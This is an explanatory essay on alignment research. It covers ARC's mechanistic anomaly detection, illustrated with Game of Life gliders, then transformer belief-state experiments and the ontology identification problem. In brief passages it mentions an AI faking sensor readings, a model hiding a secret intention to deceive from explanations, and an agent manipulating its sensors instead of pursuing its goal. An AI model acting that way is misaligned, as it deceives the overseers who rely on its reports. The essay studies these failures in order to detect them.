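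To explain the correlation, the argument has to mention gliders. ARC estimates that the five live cells of a suitable glider appear by chance with a probability of about 0.004 per cent per cell of the grid. It doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches a simple count. A glider heading from A to B can have four shapes, and each needs five particular cells to be live:

4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004 = 0.004%

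If the glider then meets no debris, it crosses A and reaches B 100 steps later. ARC concludes that gliders should produce paired signals on about 0.004 per cent of time steps. That is 40 times the rate expected by chance, but less than half the rate the scientists observed.

ARC's count ignores the cells that must be dead. Beer gives the exact density of gliders on a random board as 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, where p is the probability that a cell is live. Four of the 16 configurations travel in the right direction, so with p = 0.1 the chance falls to about 0.0007 per cent. The count also omits a factor of five, because a sensor fires when any of the glider's five live cells is on top of it. With both corrections the chance is about 0.0033 per cent, so the two omissions nearly cancel.

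A more serious problem is that most gliders form after the board starts running. Beer found that the surroundings destroy almost all the gliders that appear by chance on a random starting board. Almost all those present one step later are new, and new ones keep forming long afterwards. ARC acknowledges that its argument leaves out gliders that form later, and that a better argument would include them. Because gliders also form later, even ordinary ones have many different origins, which matters when ARC turns the explanation into a detector.

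### From explanation to detector

According to the explanation, paired signals often occur because a glider's five cells appear and then nothing gets in the glider's way. To find out whether a particular pair came from a glider, one checks whether both things happened in that run of the model. The explanation "captures" the example if they did; otherwise, the signals had some other cause. A scientist could make this check by reading the explanation and working out what a glider is. ARC wants a procedure that works without anyone understanding the explanation, since the explanation of a large neural network might be far too long to read.

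A realistic explanation of the correlation would also include causes other than gliders. ARC's example is an acorn, a small pattern that grows explosively and might occasionally trigger both sensors. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent of the correlation and acorns for the rest. A detector that accepted every cause in the full explanation would accept acorns too.

ARC considered looking for the simplest explanation that accounts for most of the correlation, hoping it would leave out the acorns, but doesn't expect this to always work. It prefers to set a threshold, such as 99.9 per cent, and search for any explanation that accounts for at least that much of the correlation in the training data but doesn't capture the new example. If there is one, the new example may not be a glider. This test flags an acorn, because an explanation that leaves out the acorns still accounts for 99.99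 per cent of the correlation.

The method also rejects some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern of live cells that emits a stream of gliders. A glider from a gun crosses both sensors in the normal way, but the explanation covers only gliders that were there at the start. If guns are rare enough in the training data, an explanation that leaves them out stays above the threshold, and the detector rejects their gliders. The detector therefore detects anything unusual in the chain of events that leads to a paired signal, including events before the glider existed.

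They could add examples of gun-made gliders to the data, but ARC is mainly concerned with cases where nobody can label such examples reliably. For example, perhaps glider guns exist only in worlds with advanced AI, which could also fake the sensor readings.

### The latest common cause

ARC's proposed repair uses both sensors. The glider passing A is a cause of both signals, and so is whatever made the glider earlier, whether the gun or the random start. Once A has fired, later events can affect only B's signal, so the glider at A is the latest common cause of the two signals. If the scientists could point to the latest common cause, the glider's origin would no longer matter.

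To do this, ARC would search only among explanations that account for three things:

1. the correlation between A and B in the training data
2. the fact that A fired in the new example
3. the fact that B fired in the new example

If one of these explanations accounts for all three but not for the connection between A and B in the new example, that example may not be a glider.

Suppose a glider came from a gun. To explain the correlation in the training data, an explanation has to include the step "if a glider passes A and meets no debris, it will reach B". To explain why B fired this time, it has to establish that a glider did pass A and met no debris. Together these steps explain the paired signal, so any explanation that covers both the correlation and B's firing also captures the connection, and the detector accepts the glider. If two unrelated events had set off the sensors, an explanation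 could cover each event without connecting them, so the detector would reject the example.

A correlation is normally a property of many examples, and it isn't clear what it means to explain one in a single example. ARC thinks this can make sense for cumulant propagation, a kind of heuristic argument that carries summary statistics such as averages and correlations through a computation step by step. ARC doesn't know whether the idea works more generally, and says it can't properly evaluate the proposal while its notion of a heuristic argument remains informal.

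### Borderline cases

If the repair works, ARC expects these verdicts:

| What happens between A and B | Is the signal due to a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes A and a different one passes B | No |
| Debris stops the glider, but a new one forms nearby and travels to B | No |
| The glider hits debris and starts to fall apart, then hits more debris and recovers | Probably not |
| The glider came from a gun or another unusual source | Hopefully yes |
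| Machinery clears the debris out of the glider's way | Hopefully yes |

The glider that recovers would count as the same glider only if such double collisions were common enough in the training data to exceed the scientists' threshold. Beer's answer depends only on what happens on the board. The original glider survives if disturbances push it from one glider configuration to another, however rare they are, but it is gone if the pattern stops being a glider for even one step.

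Whether the cleared-path example counts depends on how the scientists describe what they are looking for. The machinery helps explain why the glider arrived at all, but the glider's own motion explains the delay of exactly 100 steps. ARC thinks the example is more likely to count if the scientists ask for the cause of the delay.

ARC applies the same reasoning to strawberries. People notice that a certain shape, colour, smell and taste tend to occur together, and a strawberry is whatever normally causes this. A strawberry picked by a robot should count, but an atom-for-atom copy should not, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason, which is that a machine copied them. The post's author first thought excluding the copy was a flaw, but later came to see it as correct. Someone who asks an AI to move them across town doesn't want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at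 the destination. Unlike Beck and Ramstead's boundary types, ARC's method can distinguish an original from such a copy, because it depends on how the object came about.

That sensitivity to origins also made the detector reject gliders from guns. ARC wants to ignore a glider's origin but not a strawberry's, and the difference has to come from which correlations people choose to explain. Something that travels explains two sensor firings 100 steps apart, while the ancestry of strawberries explains why their many properties occur together.

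### Explanations that exclude a single case

The detector looks for any explanation that accounts for the training data but not the new example, so it can reject every new example.

A tenth of the cells on the large board start live, so when an ordinary glider crosses the sensors, it is easy to find four cells far from its path that started live. Those particular four cells all start live in only 0.01 per cent of runs. The explanation that a glider travels from A to B can then be split into two cases, one where those four cells all start live and one where they don't. The second case alone accounts for about 99.99 per cent of the correlation, which is above the threshold, but it doesn't cover the new example. The detector would therefore reject an ordinary glider because of four cells that had nothing to do with it. We can find such a set of cells for every new example.

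ARC hopes to rule this out by looking at the structure of explanations. The part that explains how a glider gets from A to B never uses the assumption about the four cells, so one could say that it still captures examples in which the assumption is false. Alternatively, one could start with a single explanation that doesn't involve the four cells and only remove parts from it. The search would then never reach the divided explanation, because it isn't a part of the original. ARC considers both approaches plausible but hasn't worked out either in detail.

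### What became of the programme

The detector needs a good explanation to start with, and ARC's recent work has focused on finding explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal the organisation adopted in 2025, to predict a neural network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the average from the network's weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

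ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with whole numbers. A number's score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If someone checks 1,000 of them and the scores add up to 40, a sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates the average at 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that the scores are evenly balanced and unrelated to one another, so it treats the checked scores as no evidence about the rest. It divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets an average very close to zero. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could find and add to the estimate.

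The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. The clearest success so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, the same technique ARC hoped would make sense of a correlation in a single example. ARC has also developed fairly general methods for problems it can express as averages of random products.

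These results don't yet help with gliders, because a network with random weights has learned nothing and so contains no concepts to find. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the move to such networks as a step towards simpler models. In earlier work, methods that examined a network's internals had also beaten naive sampling. To handle trained networks, ARC would have to identify the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimates. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

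In the worst case, a finished network can't be explained. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no feasible analysis of them would find the equivalent of a glider. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a different objection, that an explanation has limited room and there has to be a reason for it to include what people care about. A model's secret intention to deceive might contribute nothing to its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out, along with countless other irrelevant details. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting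 ones.

ARC calls the general idea behind the detector mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model's output looks good for the usual reasons. The *Mike's-Eye View* lists it as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically precise conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, although some people at ARC remain optimistic.

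Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its agenda as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will learn this within six to twelve months. Christiano still believes that explanations will let people define a training goal by the causes of what they observe, as in the glider example. ARC has spent little time on this use of explanations recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

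## A transformer's activations: prediction states inside a trained network

ARC had to assume that its model contained a Game of Life board. Computational mechanics predicts what activity should look like inside a network trained on a process with hidden states. Since 2024, experimenters have tested this prediction on transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. It holds a list of numbers at each token's position, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and position are the activations, which are the low-level variables here. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each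 position separately.

### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process has a state that the observer never sees, and it emits a token each time the state updates. Many of the experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and a matching token for each: A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

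An observer who knows these numbers can predict as well as possible by keeping a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. After token x, the belief η becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x.

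Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3. An A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next token is B. The chance that the process is now in state 2 and has emitted B is 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.075 × 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.075 × 0.05 × 0.85, or 0.09669. The other states work the same way:

| Hidden state | Belief after A | Chance of being there and emitting B | Belief after AB |
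|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.05794 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.09669 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.00853 | 0.052 |
| Total | 1 | 0.16316 | 1 |

The observer never becomes certain of the hidden state, and new sequences keep producing new beliefs, so three hidden states produce infinitely many belief states. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle into a smaller region towards one corner. Repeating these maps produces a fractal, in which each part contains smaller copies of the whole pattern.

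If the process has no superfluous hidden states, two pasts lead to the same belief exactly when they share a causal state. Even a network trained only to predict the next token needs information about later tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a coin toss. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next token even odds of being 0 or 1, and so does one who has just seen 01. But the second observer also knows that the token after next will be 0, and would predict worse one step later without that knowledge.

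The proof behind this argument covers recurrent networks, which carry forward only a summary of the past. A transformer can access the earlier tokens at every step, so experiments have to test whether it keeps a belief state.

### The first experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position on Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens. For every possible sequence, they calculated the correct belief b and recorded the activations a after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that brought Wa + c closest to b.

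The resulting points reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 or less in each probability. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

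Mess3 is a limited test because the belief can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, so a network that stored only those probabilities would contain the same information. A second process provides stronger evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

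The researchers found these beliefs only by joining the activations from all the layers into one long list, because no single layer contained them. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this second process perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require the linear form they found.

### How attention changes the update

The update formula processes tokens one at a time, whereas attention processes all the earlier positions at once and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what a single layer can do under this restriction. Each token contributes a separate correction to the starting belief, and the correction shrinks with distance. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states,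 a token n places back is weighted by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. In the example above, this is 0.85ⁿ, so a token ten places back has about a fifth of its original influence.

Adding separate corrections doesn't give the correct belief. In the example, A alone implies a current belief of (0.77, 0.11, 0.11), and B alone implies (0.075, 0.85, 0.075). Adding both corrections to the starting belief gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which isn't a set of probabilities because one value is negative. The correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The matrix formula in Piotrowski and colleagues' paper gives smaller corrections in the same directions, because it omits what a token reveals about the previous state.

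The networks behaved much as this account predicts. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one, and the MLP then transformed it into the correct one. The predicted intermediate pattern was close to the observed one when each state emitted its own token with probability 0.2 to 0.6, and less accurate outside that range.

1 − 3x is negative when x is greater than 1/3. The process then tends to leave its state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with one attention head (one set of weights) learned an incomplete pattern and predicted worse than a network with two. The two-head network learned the full pattern, with its heads contributing in opposite directions. The form a belief takes inside a network therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data, and someone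 looking for the exact belief state immediately after attention would miss it.

### Separate parts in separate subspaces

One belief state covers the whole process, but if the process has several parts, a network could store either a probability for every combination of their states or a separate belief about each part. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these a transformer learns, using five independent parts, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step the network received one of 432 tokens, with no indication that each token encoded five separate outputs.

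With five parts that each have three possible states, storing beliefs about every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while storing a separate belief about each part takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in activations, whereas beliefs about combinations would have needed 135. The beliefs about different parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces (sets of directions).

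The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. This makes the correct beliefs about the parts depend on one another, so storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and expanded them only later. When a network represents parts separately, this may therefore reflect how networks learn as well as how the world is divided.

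*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to parts that influence each other. Two simulated agents took turns, each responding to the other's last action. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The team then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those the new belief implied, which shows that the network uses these beliefs. This kind of edit did not work for some other processes.

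In a version of the game of telephone with five agents, representing beliefs about each agent separately takes 40 dimensions, while representing them jointly takes 59,048. The trained networks stayed within one dimension of the separate representation on the measures the team used. But when the team hid one agent's actions in a two-agent process, the beliefs about the agents became entangled, and ideal prediction required about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Whether something appears as a separate part depends on which variables an observer records.

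Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. As with Markov blankets, a division can exist without being the right one, and they leave open which division a network will favour when several are possible. Their agents also had fixed channels in the data, so nothing moved between channels the way a glider moves between cells.

### Models trained on natural text

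All these networks learned from artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each of 40 hidden Markov processes, they prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by the process, such as a string of Fs, Qs and Vs. At the best layer, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief shifted the model's predictions to match it, but inserting an unrelated one did not.

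The high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of the processes examined in detail, activations produced by unrelated random letters also fit the beliefs implied by those letters surprisingly well. The stronger evidence is that real sequences usually fit even better, by amounts that correlated with the theoretical prediction. The models had learned from natural text but were tested on strings of letters. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly tested Llama 3.2 on series of numbers. When the numbers switched to a new distribution, the model's estimate of the average shifted quickly and its uncertainty rose temporarily, settling after about 300 tokens.

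Jerpelea (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While one language model wrote text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. A hidden process on a ring set the direction, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then changed to a neighbouring one. A new network trained only on the text tracked the hidden state with an R² of 0.49. It correctly identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with access to the first model's probabilities.

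However, a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from detecting traces of the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 from learning how the state moves. The original network's average activations for the eight states contained a circle in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while the control network's contained no such circle.

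In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model in which nobody had planted a variable. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list. Grouping related features produced 13 candidates whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. In five of them, the position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three groups of randomly chosen features.

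This is weak evidence for belief states. A position in a triangle consists of two free numbers, which gives it an advantage over any single feature, whatever the triangle represents. If the five passes had been distributed by chance among all 16 groups, the three random groups would still all have failed about 29 per cent of the time. The most promising candidate seemed to represent grammatical person, but a second model used as a judge could not identify one of its three corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require texts in which the hidden variable is known.

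### The same information in different places

A glider moves across cells, while a network's information about one thing can move between layers, token positions and directions in the residual stream. This can happen as the network processes a text or during training.

Feature directions can change sharply between a transformer's early layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the directions of features in successive layers. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8 per cent of the features in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1, but only 16 per cent of those in layer 1 had no close match in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 82.8 and 51.9 per cent, falling below 5 per cent in later layers. A missing match doesn't show that the information is gone, since the next layer may encode it in another direction, just as a glider continues in different cells as it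 moves.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes a method closer to computational mechanics. The method trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next, starting at the output and working backwards.

The information at a fixed location can also change. In the model studied in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026), decoding a position's activations tended to give the current token in layers 0 to 6 and the next token in layers 21 to 26. Several positions may also hold information about the same thing. If a text describes Alice in one sentence and Bob in the next, a network might store Alice's height as a trait of the "current" person at the first full stop and of the "previous" person at the second. *Slot Machines* (2026) looks for such changes using a set of linear classifiers and a switch that chooses between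 them at each position. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) lists its reliance on a single position as a known gap, and cites evidence that models encode a request's harmfulness at one token and whether to refuse it at a later one.

Training also moves a network's activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined two saved copies, or checkpoints, of Pythia-70m, a small language model, from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of its training. A description of the activations fitted at one checkpoint explained 91 per cent of their variance there, a score of 0.91. At the other checkpoint it scored −0.86, much worse than guessing the average activation. Rotating the activations to line up with the earlier ones raised the score to 0.73. Much of the structure had therefore survived in new directions.

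Shorter training can turn concept directions much less. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), concept directions in one layer turned by about 11 to 15 degrees over 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

To follow a feature through training, researchers can fit a separate dictionary of features at each checkpoint and match features between checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features that respond to the same samples and joins successive matches into a lineage, which ends if the correlation falls below 0.5. This resembles the persistence condition for a coherent structure, but uses similarity of response instead of a lightcone. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that such matching is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. The guarantee that natural latents can be translated between models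 would help only if these features were natural latents, which nobody has shown.

*Learning to Read Out* instead fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints, giving each feature a permanent number and a separate direction at each checkpoint. The tokens that activate a feature can also change, so its meaning may not stay the same even though its number does. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a shared dictionary for the larger Pythia-1B. Early features responded to particular tokens, and later ones to abstract categories such as nouns formed from verbs. When the checkpoints were further apart in training, more of the dictionary's features never became active.

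### Why lightcones don't carry over

An activation in a transformer can depend only on lower layers, at its own position and earlier ones, so it has a past lightcone of a kind. But attention can carry information from the first position to the thousandth in a single layer, so distance along the text doesn't limit influence. An elementary automaton's past lightcone contains 121 cells after ten steps, while after ten layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per position, such as Qwen3.5-9B, the past lightcone at position 1,000 contains about 41 million numbers.

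The thousand tokens determine all the other values, so size is a lesser obstacle than the future lightcone. That lightcone includes the higher layers at the same position, whose values the same tokens also determine exactly. Two texts would share a local causal state only if they produced identical activations there, so almost every text would have its own state. Comparing future tokens instead of future activations would again produce a belief state about the whole text.

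Labels also would not transfer between places as they do on a grid. The network applies the same weights at every position, which gives some justification for pooling positions, but each layer has different weights, so a label learned at layer 5 has no meaning at layer 6. Rupe and Crutchfield's definition of a coherent structure cannot be applied, because the numbers within one activation have no spatial order and ordinary text provides no regularly repeating background.

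A belief state also doesn't pick out objects. Shai and colleagues note that in chess or Othello, the belief state corresponds to the entire board. Similarly, a network that predicted the Game of Life perfectly from full views of the board would need to represent every live cell that mattered for the future. Its belief state would include any gliders but wouldn't mark which cells belonged to them. It could help if the network devoted a separate subspace to a glider, but the experiments with independent and interacting parts did not test moving objects.

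The theory also describes an ideal predictor of a given process. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how a real network will generalize to sequences it was never trained on.

A belief about a glider would not be a goal, even if it were perfectly isolated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its choices by assuming that each choice depends on a degree of belief and on preferences. Two agents could have the same beliefs about where a glider is and differ only in their preferences, with one tracking it to shield it and the other to destroy it.

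## A goal about a moving object: what the methods fix and what they leave open

An agent meant to shield a glider needs accurate beliefs about it, but someone also has to connect the word "glider" in the agent's goal to something in the agent's model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that this connection is the conceptually difficult part of telling a machine what people want, more difficult than the values themselves.

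### Values that refer to a person's own model

People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. In a statistical description of the mind, such things are latent variables in a person's world-model. Yet people want the things themselves to go well, and don't just want to believe that they are.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that learns what someone values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Few of the pictures show it, so the person usually ranks that world as highly as the others. When the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

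Watching what people do also can't show everything they value. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so nothing they do can reveal that concern. And some latent variables match nothing in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do about that value.

If the AI plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may not exist in that model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

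### Diamonds in an unfamiliar physics

The same difficulty arises when a single agent's model improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. Its programmers then replace the model with a quantum one that contains no clearly defined atoms. The goal now refers to nothing in the model, so the agent can't plan until someone reinterprets the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

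One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same format whatever the physics. De Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what the programmers want, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the sensors than to achieve what they want.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online AI alignment reference, examines a goal that looks easy to define: turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent pursuing this goal has unlimited computing power, and its programmers know only the physics of 1900. They therefore let it consider only universes made of classical atoms, where a program can count these bonds directly.

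Experiments then produce quantum results. The agent can't consider a quantum universe, so it settles on the simplest atomic universe that fits its data. That universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamond outside the simulation and would treat the diamonds in front of it as worthless, just as if it valued only diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms.

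A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no formula for it. The step also involves choices about value. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds are made of parts and chimpanzees have some of them.

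According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new particles, and that change would break a goal written for the old representation just as badly as new physics would.

### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one after an ontology shift. The old model (subscript 0) and the new model (subscript 1) each have a finite set of hidden states. In each model, the matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

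The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If the old goal gives each old state a utility, the utility of a new state is the average over the old states it maps to. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. The method chooses both to minimize the sum of:

- D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) and D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹), for every action x
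- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution approximates the first. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows the description in the text.)

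De Blanc's test case is a corridor that the agent believes has four positions. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches from random starting values gave this map:

| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

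The right end remains the goal, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third of the four positions, the same map would give new position 4 a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. But "the third position" could equally have meant the third from the left.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It may also attach the translated goal to the wrong object, because its criterion uses only the structure of the two models. If neither the agent's sensors nor its actions distinguish two identical objects, exchanging them in the map leaves the score unchanged. The same problem arises with Wentworth's example of strangers whom a person values but never meets or affects.

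### One particle, three versions of the goal

The following example is constructed for illustration. It uses Rule 54's γ⁻ particle, which moves left and shows up at step 0 as an even number of 1s in cells 6 to 9, where the background would have an odd number. An agent that can flip cells must keep this particle in existence. Its programmer considers three versions of the goal:

- Fixed cells: cells 6 to 9 must contain an even number of 1s.
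- Template: somewhere in the row, four adjacent cells must read 0011 or 1010, the two forms that this particle's even group takes.
- Traced region: starting from cells 6 to 9, there must be a departure from the background at every step, within one cell of where it was the step before.

| Event | Fixed cells | Template | Traced region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particle moves | Fails at step 1 | Holds | Holds |
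| An identical particle appears elsewhere | Holds if either particle is passing exactly through cells 6–9 | Holds if either particle survives | Follows the original |
| The particle collides with a γ⁺ | Unaffected unless it happens at cells 6–9 | Holds for two steps in every four | Holds, because the region continues as a β |
| The model switches to coarser cells | Cells 6–9 are no longer in the model | Can't be checked | Needs a new background and a new starting point |

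The fixed-cell goal fails because the object moves away from those cells, just as a glider leaves its original five. It would also make the agent keep rebuilding a mismatch in cells 6 to 9. The template lets the agent abandon the original object as long as it keeps a copy somewhere.

It is harder to judge whether a γ⁻ survives a collision. When it meets a γ⁺ head-on, the two form a stationary β. The β's two even groups are 1100 and 0011 at one step, 0101 and 1010 at the next, then both 1111, then both 0000. The template therefore matches a γ⁻ for two steps, fails to match for two, and then matches again, though the traced region never breaks. One could say that the γ⁻ survives, because the β is a bound state of two γs, or that it is gone, because the β is a particle in its own right. A larger template covering several rows would not match the β at all, but choosing that template would already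 assume that the γ⁻ is gone.

For the last event, suppose the agent saves memory by recording only how many 1s each block of four cells contains. In the background, every block then has one 1 at one step and three at the next. The γ⁻ becomes a border between blocks that are out of step:

| Step | Number of 1s in each block |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
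| 4 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |

The agent can find the particle again by identifying the new background and looking for departures from it. It must then match one of them to the region it was tracing before. This is easy if the two models share coordinates, but otherwise requires a map like de Blanc's.

A β may be harder to find. With one placement of the blocks, its counts are 3, 3, 2, 3 at the first step, then all 1s, all 3s and all 1s over the next three. The row therefore looks like background for three steps in every four, and the object would register as destroyed under a goal that traced visible departures from the background. Moving the block boundaries by two cells makes the β visible at every step. Local causal states would do better because they depend on the past as well as the present. With lightcones three steps deep in both directions, the earlier 2 distinguishes the β from the background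 because it predicts another 2.

### Four tasks

The example involves four tasks, which different methods perform under different assumptions:

| Task | Methods | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: finding candidate objects | Local causal states, moving Markov blankets | Suitable measurements and enough data, plus a regular background for coherent structures or a good statistical model for blankets |
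| Tracking: following one object through time | The persistence condition, Biehl and Virgo's reactions, Wentworth's boundary around a flower | An unbroken track, an unambiguous set of movements, or hidden detail that lasts |
| Classification: recognizing an object's kind | State labels, boundary types | The same measurements at the same resolution |
| Selection: choosing which object the goal means | None from the data alone | Information about the person or agent whose goal it is |

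Suppose three programmers look at the same Rule 54 row. The first wants this γ⁻ to survive, the second wants at least one γ⁻ to exist somewhere, and the third would accept the β instead. The spacetime field is the same for all three, so no calculation that uses only the field can return the right answer for each of them. If the field were large enough to contain the programmers, it might contain the answer, but finding that answer would require studying the programmers rather than the particle.

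Methods that seem to select an object rely on people to specify which one. In Wentworth's method, the user starts by drawing a boundary around one flower. In ARC's, the scientists choose the two sensor signals whose latest common cause counts as the glider.

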